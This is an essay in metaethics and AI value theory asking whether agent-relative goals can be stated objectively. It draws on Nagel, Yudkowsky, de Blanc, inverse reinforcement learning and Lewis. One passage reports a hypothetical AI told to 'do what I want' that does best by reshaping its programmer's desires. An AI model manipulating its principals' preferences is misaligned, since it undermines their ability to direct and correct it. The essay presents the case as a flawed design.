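# Can agent-relative goals be described objectively from outside the agent?

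## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers usually use "agent-relative goal" to mean a goal whose content refers back to the agent who has it, such as the goal that my children do well or that I keep my promises. People also use the phrase more loosely for any goal that one agent has and others lack. Whether an outsider can describe such goals objectively depends largely on which sense we mean and on what we mean by "objectively". The question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what evaluative claims mean and what could make them true, and work on it draws heavily on the philosophy of language.

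Walter and Ruth both collect stamps. Walter wants there to be more stamps in the world and doesn't mind who owns them, so a large print run in Peru would please him even if he got none of the stamps. Ruth wants her own collection to grow, so she doesn't care about the print run.

A goal is *relative in ownership* if it is peculiar to one agent only because nobody else has it. Walter's wish would be like this if nobody else shared it, since a full statement of what he wants mentions stamps but not Walter. A goal is *relative in content*, the usual philosophical sense of "agent-relative", if a full statement of it has to refer back to its holder. Ruth's wish is like this, and would be even if everyone on earth came to want the same thing, each for his or her own collection. A goal is *agent-neutral* if its full statement contains no such reference. Walter's goal is therefore agent-neutral,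 even if he is the only one who has it. The same is true of the goal of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that ultimately wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

A goal can belong to an agent without being about that agent, but the two are easy to confuse. Joel Feinberg describes a famous instance in *Psychological Egoism*. People have concluded that every act is selfish because every voluntary act springs from some motive of the agent's own. The premise is a tautology and the conclusion doesn't follow, because a motive is selfish because of its objective, not because of whose motive it is. The distinction is harder to see in ordinary examples. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, opens with a promise to collect someone from work, which he calls "a fact about me, and a reason just for me". The promise has both features, whereas Walter's goal is just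 his but isn't about him.

### Testing a goal for agent-relativity

In this report, a goal is a ranking of possible outcomes, where an outcome is a way the whole world might go. For any two outcomes, one ranks higher or they tie. Walter ranks outcomes by how many stamps exist, and Ruth ranks them by how many stamps Ruth owns. Defining goals this way makes the comparison between Walter's and Ruth's exact, but it leaves out how strongly either of them feels and fits some concerns poorly. T. M. Scanlon, for example, has argued that not every reason is a reason to bring about some state of affairs.

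The standard test for whether a reason is agent-relative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out in detail, comes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel wrote every reason in one general form: for every person p and event A, if A has the feature R, then p has some reason to promote A. The reason is agent-relative if p occurs in R, as in "will make p's friend happy", and agent-neutral if it does not, as in "will make someone happy". Nagel called a p that occurs in R a free agent variable, because nothing within R ties it to a particular person and only the opening words "for every person p" do.

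Nagel was writing about reasons, and philosophers have never settled what kind of thing the distinction sorts. Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, lists values, reasons, principles, whole theories, rules and predicates among the candidates. Applying it to goals is an extension, and it needs one adjustment. Nagel's formula opens with "for every person", so it hands the reason to everybody, and nobody thinks that everybody has Walter's goal. The fix is to ask only about those who do have it:

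- Walter's goal: anyone p who has it ranks outcomes by how many stamps exist.
- Ruth's goal: anyone p who has it ranks outcomes by how many stamps p owns.

The letter turns up in the second ranking and not in the first.

Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984. On his account, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* illustrates agent-relative aims with the example that I am to care for my family and you for yours. In the case of the collectors, someone who adopts Walter's goal becomes his ally, and the two can pool their money, whereas someone who adopts Ruth's goal becomes her rival at the next auction. Walter's ally may live nearer a printing works and so have different things to do, but Parfit set that kind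 of difference aside because it would make every reason agent-relative.

Names can mislead here. Suppose Ruth's brother wants Ruth's collection to grow. His goal names a person, but the person isn't him, and any convert would share his aim, so it is agent-neutral. In the other direction, one could write Ruth's goal as "that Ruth's collection grow" and the back-reference would seem to vanish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses this difficulty against Philip Pettit, who looked for a pronoun referring back to the agent in the full statement of the reason itself. If a reason is simply a fact, such as the fact that a beer would make a certain man happy, one can state it fully with his name and no pronoun at all. Looking at the general form, as Nagel did, avoids the trouble. (Something may still go missing when Ruth's "my" becomes "Ruth's", if hers is a self-locating goal, one she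 has about herself as herself.)

### Three senses of "objective"

In 1970 Nagel called agent-neutral reasons "objective" and agent-relative reasons "subjective". In that usage, an objective agent-relative reason is a contradiction in terms. He later adopted Parfit's terms, which leaves "objective" free for other uses. The word has at least three other meanings, and arguments about goals go wrong when people switch between them.

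A claim is **statable without taking up a perspective** if anyone can make it, from any position, and still say the same thing. "Ruth wants Ruth's collection to grow" qualifies. So does "every collector wants her own collection to grow", although "her" looks like a word that depends on the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the parallel sentence "Every young girl rode her bike", in which "her" works like a variable, as in "every x rode x's bike". The pronoun doesn't make the sentence's meaning change with the speaker. Relativity in content therefore doesn't rule out objectivity in this sense.

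Nagel once argued for the stronger claim that nobody could recognise agent-relative reasons *as reasons* from a fully impersonal standpoint. He gave up the argument after criticism from Nicholas Sturgeon, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely regard it as a failure.

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, defines objective truth as truth that does not depend on the attitudes or opinions of any person or group. His example of a claim that is not objectively true is the rule about which side of the road to drive on. An American who thinks that drivers in the United States should keep left is plainly mistaken, but only because Americans happen to have adopted the other convention.

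Two claims about Walter need separate treatment. The first is that a world with two billion stamps ranks above a world with one billion when worlds are ordered by number of stamps. This is objective, because it is arithmetic and would be true if Walter had never lived. The second is that Walter has this ordering as his goal. This is a fact about Walter's attitudes, so it isn't objective by the letter of Beebe's definition, though by that standard hardly anything in psychology would be. But it doesn't depend on anybody *else's* attitudes, which is what matters for describing Walter from outside. It would still be true if a neighbour found the goal ridiculous or refused to believe that Walter had it. The second claim is therefore objective in a slightly weaker sense.

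**Binding on everyone.** A principle is objective in this sense if it applies to all agents, whether or not they accept it. Nothing said so far suggests that Walter's goal applies to Ruth. She can inspect the ordering by number of stamps, but it gives her no reason to print any.

So a goal can be objective in the first two senses and not in the third. Anyone who infers "objectively, there ought to be more stamps" from "it is an objective fact that this outcome is best by Walter's goal" has changed the meaning of "objective". Whether a goal is binding also doesn't depend on whether its content is neutral or relative. Walter's goal has neutral content but binds at most Walter. Ethical egoism, the doctrine that each person ought to maximise his or her own welfare, has relative content, but its defenders hold that it binds everyone.

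### "Left", "I" and "January"

A goal is distinct from the words people use to evaluate outcomes. Suppose Walter says that the print run in Peru is good, and Ruth shrugs. Whether she contradicts him depends on what kind of word "good" is, and ordinary language contains several kinds of words that it might resemble.

"The church is on the left side of the road" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a direction of travel, because a church on the left for northbound drivers is on the right for southbound drivers. The predicate is *two-place*, since it needs a direction as well as a church, whereas "has a mass of one kilogram" needs only an object. Once the direction is given, drivers going either way can agree on whether the sentence is true. Cullity makes the same point with two card players, one of whom places the draw pile on the left and the other on the right, and he thinks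 some value judgements work the same way. If his daughter and your son compete for a job and she gets it, he can call the news good and you can call it bad, and it would be silly to ask which of you is correct. He doesn't think all value judgements work like this, because people who disagree about whether the pleasure some take in violent pornography is good or bad seem to contradict each other.

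The idea extends to whole rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes philosophers who hold that, relative to Franz, outcomes in which Franz murders are worse than outcomes in which Jens murders, and that the order is reversed relative to Jens. The two rankings don't conflict, because each is relative to a different agent. It is highly controversial whether they are rankings of *value*, but that dispute doesn't affect their consistency.

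An *indexical* is a word whose contribution to what someone says changes with who speaks, when or where. Beebe's example is "I am an epistemologist", which he can say truly. A plumber who says the same sentence makes a different claim, about the plumber. To explain this, Kaplan (1978), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, separated two layers of meaning. The *character* of "I" is the rule that competent speakers know, roughly that the word refers to whoever is speaking, and it is the same for everybody. The *content* is what a speaker says with the word on a given occasion. When Kaplan said "I was insulted yesterday", the content was roughly that of "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973", and anyone could have expressed that content at any time. "I" is also *rigid*, meaning that when Kaplan uses it, it refers to him in whatever circumstances he describes, including ones in which he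 never speaks.

What "left" and "I" refer to depends on the situation, but "left" gives the speaker more freedom. A southbound driver can talk about what is on the left for northbound traffic, whereas Walter can't use "I" to talk about Ruth. If "good" behaves like "left", Ruth can use it to say what is good relative to Walter as well as what is good relative to herself. If it behaves like "I", then "good" always refers to Ruth's standards when she says it, and she has to find other words for Walter's. According to speaker relativism, moral words behave like "I" and refer to the speaker's standards or motives. Beebe calls a view of this kind indexical moral relativism.

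A last model keeps the content fixed and lets its truth vary with the position from which someone assesses it. Beebe, following John MacFarlane, gives the example "January is a winter month". He argues that the words mean the same in Norway and in Chile, but the claim is true when assessed in one place and false in the other. (One could object that the sentence contains an unspoken "here", which would make it another indexical.) By contrast, "The number 2,377 is prime" is true from every position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) makes the same distinction within moral relativism, between views on which the content of a moral sentence shifts and views on which only its truth does. The choice matters most for disagreement. If "good" is an indexical, Walter and Ruth aren't contradicting each other. If its truth varies with the assessor, Ruth denies exactly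 what Walter asserts, and each may still be right as assessed from his or her own position.

Neither view follows from the existence of agent-relative goals or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy firmly distinguishes agent-relativity, which concerns the person who has the reason, from relativity to an appraiser, which concerns the person passing judgement. If Ruth has an agent-relative reason to bid at the auction, it is true that she has that reason no matter who says it.

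### Describing and endorsing

To *endorse* a goal is to hold it as one's own, while to describe it is to report that somebody holds it or to say which outcomes it ranks highest. Ruth can explain to a visitor that a new printing works would rank very high for Walter while still caring only about her albums. Jonathan Dancy, interpreting Nagel's later work, uses this distinction to explain the limits of the outside view. He writes that as we move away from the agent's own perspective, we can still recognise that the agent finds importance in his projects, but we lose sight of the importance itself.

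Cullity's notion of relative value falls in between. Suppose depression leaves a father unmoved by his daughter's new job. Her success is not good according to him, because it doesn't register with him as good, but Cullity holds that it is still good relative to him, because celebrating it would still be the fitting response for him. Someone who says this is making a claim about which response is fitting, and could be wrong about it even if they knew everything about the father's psychology. They need not feel like celebrating themselves. A description can therefore commit the speaker to an evaluative claim without requiring them to share the goal.

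Any goal of this kind, whoever has it, raises three questions:

1. Can an outsider state the goal in words that keep their content whoever uses them?
2. When someone calls an outcome good, or says what ought to happen, what does that wording refer to: the speaker's ranking, the agent's, or something that depends on neither?
3. Does the person who gives the description thereby take the goal on?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Walter's goal is very easy to state, but Ruth can still ignore it once it's stated. We also can't infer from how easy it is to state whether "good", when Walter says it, works like "left", like "I", or like neither.

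## An artist, an alien and a taste stated without naming its owner

An outsider can often describe a taste or a goal without mentioning whose it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, explains how with an example from old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. Fred, an imaginary artist who paints these covers, sees nothing odd in the scene. He reasons that the monster, though alien, is smart enough to see that a human woman has soft skin where its own kind has slimy scales, so it naturally prefers the woman.

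A function is a rule that takes one or more inputs, called *arguments*, and returns an output. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that Fred treats a function of two arguments as a function of one. How attractive something is depends on who is looking as well as on what they are looking at:

Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

The symbols on the right mean that the output is a number from zero upwards. Fred leaves out the admirer:

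Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

The artist treats attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, which any creature with good eyesight should be able to see. He leaves out whose taste is being applied, like someone who asks which side of the road a church is on without giving a direction of travel.

Some commenters on the original post objected that no artist ever thought this, since publishers put women on the covers to please human customers. They are surely right about the magazines, but Yudkowsky only needs the example to show the form of the mistake. Another reader gave a more familiar example, in which people with slightly different tastes argue for hours on message boards about who is really attractive.

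One way to correct Fred is to include the admirer as a second argument of the function. On an alternative that Yudkowsky considers equally valid, "sexy" stands for a function of one argument, but which function depends on the speaker. Fred's function takes account of curves, skin texture, clothing and signs of status, and someone could write out the whole calculation without mentioning Fred. Yudkowsky therefore labels it with a number, Sexiness_20934. The alien, Bloogah, uses Sexiness_72546.

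The woman scores 5 on Fred's function, Sexiness_20934, and 0.01 on Bloogah's. A slime mold scores 3 on Bloogah's. All observers can agree on these scores, and Bloogah would also get 5 for the woman if it had some reason to calculate Sexiness_20934. Fred and Bloogah differ only in which score they act on. As with Walter's ordering of worlds by stamps, the only fact about Fred here is that he uses this particular function, and finding that out may be hard.

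### Currying

A programming technique called *currying*, named after the mathematician Haskell Curry, connects the two ways of correcting Fred. It turns a function of several arguments into a chain of functions that take one argument each. For example, we can give addition both numbers at once and write plus(2, 3) = 5. Or we can give it only the 2 and get back a new function, plus(2), which adds 2 to the next number. So plus(2)(3) = 5, and plus(2)(7) = 9.

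We can do the same with Sexiness if we supply the admirer first:

Sexiness(Fred)(woman) = Sexiness_20934(woman) = 5

Both expressions give the woman the same score, but Fred's name appears only in the first. The second omits the information that this function is Fred's, so we have to record that separately if we want to predict what Fred will do. Yudkowsky thinks this is also why the mistake is so easy to make, since Fred's brain only ever runs Fred's function and nothing in the function identifies it as his.

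We can't use currying to determine which function a *word* stands for. Yudkowsky tries it on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. If "water" stands for a function that takes a world and returns its clear liquid, the word means the same on both planets but refers to different substances. If it stands for what that function returns on Earth, there is no water on Twin Earth. Yudkowsky blames the long debate on people who adopted one reading or the other without noticing. One reader of the post replied that this was the question, not a solution to it. I think the reader was right, because we still need to know which of the two our word "water" stands for, and the same would go for "sexy" and "should". But an outsider who only wants to describe Fred's taste can write out the function without using the word "sexy".

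### The paperclip goal as a function

A goal ranks whole worlds, so the corresponding two-place function takes an agent and a world. Once we fix the agent as the paperclip maximizer, we get:

U(w) = the number of paperclips in world w

Suppose world A contains a million paperclips and no people, and world B contains a thousand paperclips and eight billion people. Then U(A) = 1,000,000 and U(B) = 1,000. Someone who finds world A horrifying will still get those figures. If we fix the agent as Walter, we get a count of stamps instead.

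A goal stated as "the number of paperclips" leaves out how long they last. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. By that measure, ten paperclips that last a day (864,000 paperclip-seconds) score higher than a hundred that last an hour (360,000), though a simple count would favor the hundred. Anyone can use either measure, but an outsider who reports only that the agent "wants paperclips" hasn't said which one the agent uses.

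For Ruth's goal, by contrast, fixing Ruth as the agent gives the number of stamps that Ruth owns in w, which is also her brother's function. Currying therefore removes the information about who has the goal but keeps any reference to that person in the goal's content.

### Is the score a fact about the woman alone?

Yudkowsky claims too much when he writes that we can speak of the woman "intrinsically" having 5 units of Fred's kind of sexiness. A property is *intrinsic* if a thing has it purely because of how that thing is, and *extrinsic* if other things come into it. David Lewis, in *Extrinsic Properties*, lists being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax (a crossroads in the middle of Oxford) as properties that are at least partly extrinsic. We get the one-place predicate "is within three miles of Carfax" by fixing one argument of "is within three miles of", but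 it still isn't only about the house or person we apply it to.

Lewis held that a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, a test that Robert Francescotti quotes in *Intrinsic/Extrinsic*. A perfect duplicate of an Oxford house would not be within three miles of Carfax if it were built in Peru. Similarly, a duplicate of the woman in a world without Fred doesn't attract Fred. "Scores 5 on Sexiness_20934" does better on this test, because the function works whether or not Fred exists. But its inputs include signs of status. A duplicate of the woman, dress included, may well score 2 in a country where that dress is a servant's uniform.

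The best reply is that a fact can be objective without being intrinsic, so Yudkowsky could drop the word "intrinsically" and keep the rest of his argument. Anyone with a map can check the distance to Carfax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* uses weight as an example of an extrinsic property, and anyone with a scale can check that too. The objection matters even less for goals, because U takes an entire world as its input. A perfect duplicate of world A also contains a million paperclips, and there is nothing outside a world for the count to depend on.

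### When the taste changes

Yudkowsky says his function describes how the admirer "currently evaluates" beauty. Sexiness_20934 will always give the woman 5, so if Fred's taste changes when he is fifty, the function will no longer describe his taste.

Adding the date as another argument easily fixes this. Sexiness(Fred, 1948) and Sexiness(Fred, 1968) return two different functions. Neither function mentions Fred or changes over time. A history of Fred's taste would be a list of such functions with dates.

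It's harder if Fred wants *whatever he would want on reflection*, because his goal now seems to be about him. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a similar summary of Yudkowsky's ethics, in which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which imagines someone pressing 2, + and 3 on two calculators. One calculates 2 + 3. The other calculates what it will itself display when those keys are pressed, so any answer it displays is right. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. We ask a fixed question, such as how to keep our friends from getting hurt, even though we can't write it all down.

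He shows what goes wrong with the other design by imagining an AI with the goal "Do what I want", where "I" is its programmer. The middle column below gives his scores for four possible worlds. The last column gives the scores from a fixed function that counts X, assuming the worlds with Y contain no X.

| World | Score on "Do what I want" | Score on "amount of X" |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X; 20 of X exist | 20 | 20 |
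| Programmer strongly wants Y; 20 of X exist | 0 | 20 |
| Programmer weakly wants X; 30 of Y exist | 0 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y; 30 of Y exist | 60 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the middle column does best by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something easy to make, perhaps iron atoms, and then producing plenty of it. The scores in the last column don't depend on what he wants.

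"Whatever Fred would want on reflection" could describe either kind of goal. We could use it to find a function by working out what Fred would in fact want on reflection, labeling the result Sexiness_31007, and using it to score every world, including those in which someone has brainwashed Fred. We need to refer to Fred to find this function, but not to state it. Or the goal could be that Fred's considered wishes come true, whatever they are in the world we are scoring. That description has to mention Fred, just as the AI's goal has to mention the programmer.

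So the objection is correct about some goals, but those goals can still be described from outside the agent. "How far w satisfies what Fred would want on reflection in w" is a function from worlds to numbers. The description has to name Fred, but anyone can state it, including Bloogah, just as anyone can state "Ruth wants Ruth's collection to grow".

A bigger problem arises if Fred's reflection has no definite outcome, for example because the tastes he ended up with would depend on which arguments he heard first. We would then have a set of functions and no reason to pick one. Yudkowsky accepts that arguments can change a person's final values, and even what the person counts as an argument. He relies on all these changes growing out of one starting point, but the same starting point can lead to different final values.

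### When observer and agent divide the world differently

So far we have assumed that the things in a world are already classified as paperclips or not. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a view it calls "reductive utility", in which a world is a possible physical configuration of the universe and a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each world. But a list of particles and their positions doesn't identify which arrangements are paperclips. Somebody has to decide that, and the observer may decide differently from the agent.

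The difficulty arises even for a single agent that learns some physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and it's no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal. In this literature, an agent's *ontology* is its model of what its world contains. De Blanc proposes translating states of the new ontology into states of the old one, where the goal is defined as a function U. If we can find a map φ that does this, we can score a new state by applying φ and then U, written U∘φ.

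If φ matched the two models perfectly, we could translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the answer back, and get what the new model predicts. The same would hold in the other direction, and both models would make the same predictions about what the agent will see. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the φ with the smallest total.

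De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five positions. De Blanc's program ran ten searches from random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position corresponds to the second old position with probability 0.503 and the third with probability 0.496. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other position, which is what most people would expect.

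But the goal was easy. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give the new middle position a score of about 0.5, and the original goal doesn't determine whether that score is right. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It covers only a certain class of models, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, raises the same difficulty about an observer and an agent. People care about things they infer using their model of the world and don't sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Some of these things may not exist. If a man values the happiness of ghosts, an observer who doesn't believe in ghosts has nothing to apply the man's utility function to. A reviewer of Wentworth's post noted the similarity to de Blanc's work and suggested building the translation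 in from the start. The agent would keep one basic model in which its goal makes sense, and would consider only hypotheses that come with a map back to that model.

Wentworth thinks trees are a better case than ghosts, because even an alien with a radically different model could notice that the pattern recurs and that you can learn about other trees by examining one. Wentworth and David Lorell prove a related result in *Natural Latents* (2025). Alice and Bob make the same predictions about what they can observe, and they agree on how to divide it into two parts. Each of them has a hidden variable, and once you know its value, you can learn nothing more about one part from the other. Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her variable from Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if she can also work hers out from either part alone.

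Alice needs this condition because the rules allow Bob to use the first part itself as his variable. Her variable must then be computable from the first part alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second part alone. Conversely, anything that each part reveals on its own is shared by both, so any variable that accounts for their connection must contain it. Temperature is an example, because widely separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature and are otherwise independent of each other.

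The theorem is the best answer to the worry that two minds might share no concepts at all, but it doesn't cover every concept. We can't work out how many paperclips are in the universe by looking in one drawer, so the theorem doesn't cover that number. At most, it might cover the pattern that makes something a paperclip, which we can learn from either of two drawers. A concept that fails the theorem's condition may still happen to translate, but Alice has no guarantee that it will.

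Borderline cases remain, such as one in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, where an agent wants as much diamond as possible and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When the agent discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Chemistry doesn't settle this, because the question is what the agent cares about. Another Arbital article, *Rescuing the utility function*, recommends a default: an agent that learns that something it values consists of something else should value that instead. Someone who loves warmth, for example, should still love it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. But the article presents this as advice about how one *ought* to respond, and acknowledges that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

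An observer therefore can't assume that the agent draws its categories where the observer would. If the agent's goal settles a borderline case, the observer can write the answer into the function. If it doesn't, the observer can write two functions, one that counts carbon-14 and one that doesn't, score any world on both, and report that nothing about the agent so far decides between them. Picking one anyway would mean filling in part of the goal for the agent.

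## An observer who sees only behaviour

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can easily write it down as a function, but usually the observer has to work out the goal first. Suppose a machine at a workbench bends every piece of wire that lands in front of it into a paperclip. Someone watching through the window wants to know the machine's goal.

In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. The behaviour is given as a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every situation, including situations that never come up.

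### If the machine is rational

We assume for now that the machine always does whatever earns it the most reward. It can bend the wire into a paperclip, bend it into a hook, or leave it straight. It makes a paperclip, so we learn only that a paperclip earns at least as much as either alternative. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for the three options fit what we see. So do rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, which make a hook worth almost as much as a paperclip. Even 0, 0 and 0 fits, because every action is then tied for best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls this last kind of solution silly, but the behaviour doesn't exclude it.

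In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggest picking the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. By that standard, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 are a better choice than 1, 0.9 and 0, because the gap between the paperclip and the next best option is 1 instead of 0.1. A computer can find such a reward function efficiently, but the machine may still value hooks almost as much as paperclips.

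A better experiment would be to take away the option of making paperclips and see what the machine does. If the agent is rational, enough experiments like this would determine everything about its rewards except their scale and zero point. That ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which action is best.

### Three readings of the same machine

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. No real observer knows π completely, but they assume this one does, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

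At least three pairs fit the machine at the bench:

| Reading | Planner | Paperclip | Hook | Leave straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues paperclips competently | p₁: take the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It tries to avoid paperclips and always fails | −p₁: take the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| It has a habit and no goal | p₂: make a paperclip, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

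If we call the rewards in the first row R, the three pairs are (p₁, R), (−p₁, −R) and (p₂, 0). In the second pair, the two minus signs cancel out. In the third, the planner ignores the reward function, so we could replace the zeros with anything, even Walter's love of stamps, and the machine would still make paperclips. This is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

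An observer can explain a machine's behaviour by pairing a reward with a planner that chooses actions based on it. One general recipe gives a reward of 1 to whatever the machine does in each situation and 0 to everything else. While the machine is at its bench making paperclips, this is the same as rewarding paperclips. But if it also walks to the storeroom when it runs out of wire, the recipe rewards the walk too, as if the machine liked walking for its own sake. Most people who say that the machine wants paperclips mean that only paperclips earn a reward and that its planner looks ahead, which also fits the behaviour.

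The differences matter to anyone who wants to help the machine, because we should bring it more wire on the first reading and take the wire away on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad the problem is. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any helper could have on any reward function.

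### Why simplicity doesn't help

The second reading looks contrived, so it's tempting to say that we should prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, we can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
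2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of the three pairs above. So none of them is much more complex than the policy.
3. The three pairs are therefore all about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function of any pair, including the correct one, we also get a pair that produces the same behaviour and has about the same complexity, but has the opposite goal. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants paperclips from one that hates them.

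They conjecture that the problem is even worse for human beings, because the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the silly ones. It has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the right answer. The formal results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right pair takes a single character, though we would need to know the right pair to design it.

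An observer could also examine the agent's internal workings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has a pair of tens, which is unlikely. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. These goals are opposites here, yet both explain the call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find a rule for calling when the cards give her a better than even chance, or one for calling when Bob's manner suggests she will lose. We could then tell which goal she had, provided we knew which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't settle an agent's goal, but it leaves open whether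 all the physical facts together would.

### Patterns that a physicist would miss

People attribute goals to each other and make good predictions by doing so. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this method the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, and so can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it works is objective.

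He also considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. It does stay put, but we already knew it would and chose the desire to match. The same objection applies to the habit reading and to the recipe that rewards whatever the machine does, because we need to know the machine's policy before we can write either down. If someone removes the machine's pliers, neither yields a prediction until we learn what the machine does without them. But an observer who thinks the machine wants paperclips expects it to look for another tool.

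*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related test. An animal that looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, shows a unity in its behaviour that we are unlikely to find in its chemistry. By this test, a machine that makes one fixed series of movements whenever wire touches a sensor has only a habit. If it also borrows pliers and fetches wire from the storeroom, we have reason to say it has a goal.

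Successful predictions don't settle whether the machine wants paperclips or hates them. An observer who thinks it hates paperclips and always chooses the worst way of avoiding them would also expect it to look for another tool. Dennett's method excludes this reading only because it starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption when it has to. The success of the predictions shows that there is a pattern in the behaviour, but the assumption of rationality determines which of the two opposite goals we attribute to the machine.

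### Is rationality part of what "wanting" means?

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives a reason for making that assumption. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances, and asks what makes it true that Karl believes and wants one thing rather than another. He isn't asking how anyone could find this out in practice. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that several common objections to Lewis's theory come from misunderstanding how it is supposed to work.

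Lewis lists six principles, two of which matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires that he believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing. Lewis expects the objection that these standards are only our opinion, and replies that it would be no better to use an opinion we don't hold.

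We need both principles to rule out that the machine hates paperclips. Rationalization excludes an agent that always picks what it likes least. But it allows that the machine might hate paperclips and believe that bending wire destroys them, since its behaviour would then make sense. Charity rules this out, because the machine has seen its pile of paperclips grow and has no reason to hold that belief.

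Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Lewis thinks this assumption is already part of the concept of desire. His principles partly define "belief" and "desire", so what the reading with the minus signs ascribes to the machine isn't a desire. This seems right about rationality, but the part of Charity that concerns desires is harder to apply to the machine. Under that part, we look for basic values like our own, so we would have to ask whether the machine is making paperclips to sell. Lewis allows that upbringing can change what people value (some learn to like raw eel), but a paperclip maximizer shares no basic values with us. He meant his principles as a theory of persons, and anyone who applies them to such an agent has to drop the part about desires.

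Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later decided that we should interpret Karl in whatever way works best for his kind as a whole. He gives the example of a defective pocket calculator, which still has a number stored in its register even if the state that stores it no longer has its usual effects. Suppose a thousand machines of one model skilfully avoid making paperclips, but another of the same model has crossed wires and makes them all day. Lewis could say that this one is trying to avoid paperclips and failing. So the second reading in the table can be true of an agent, but only in exceptional cases, and the observer at the window would need to know about the other machines.

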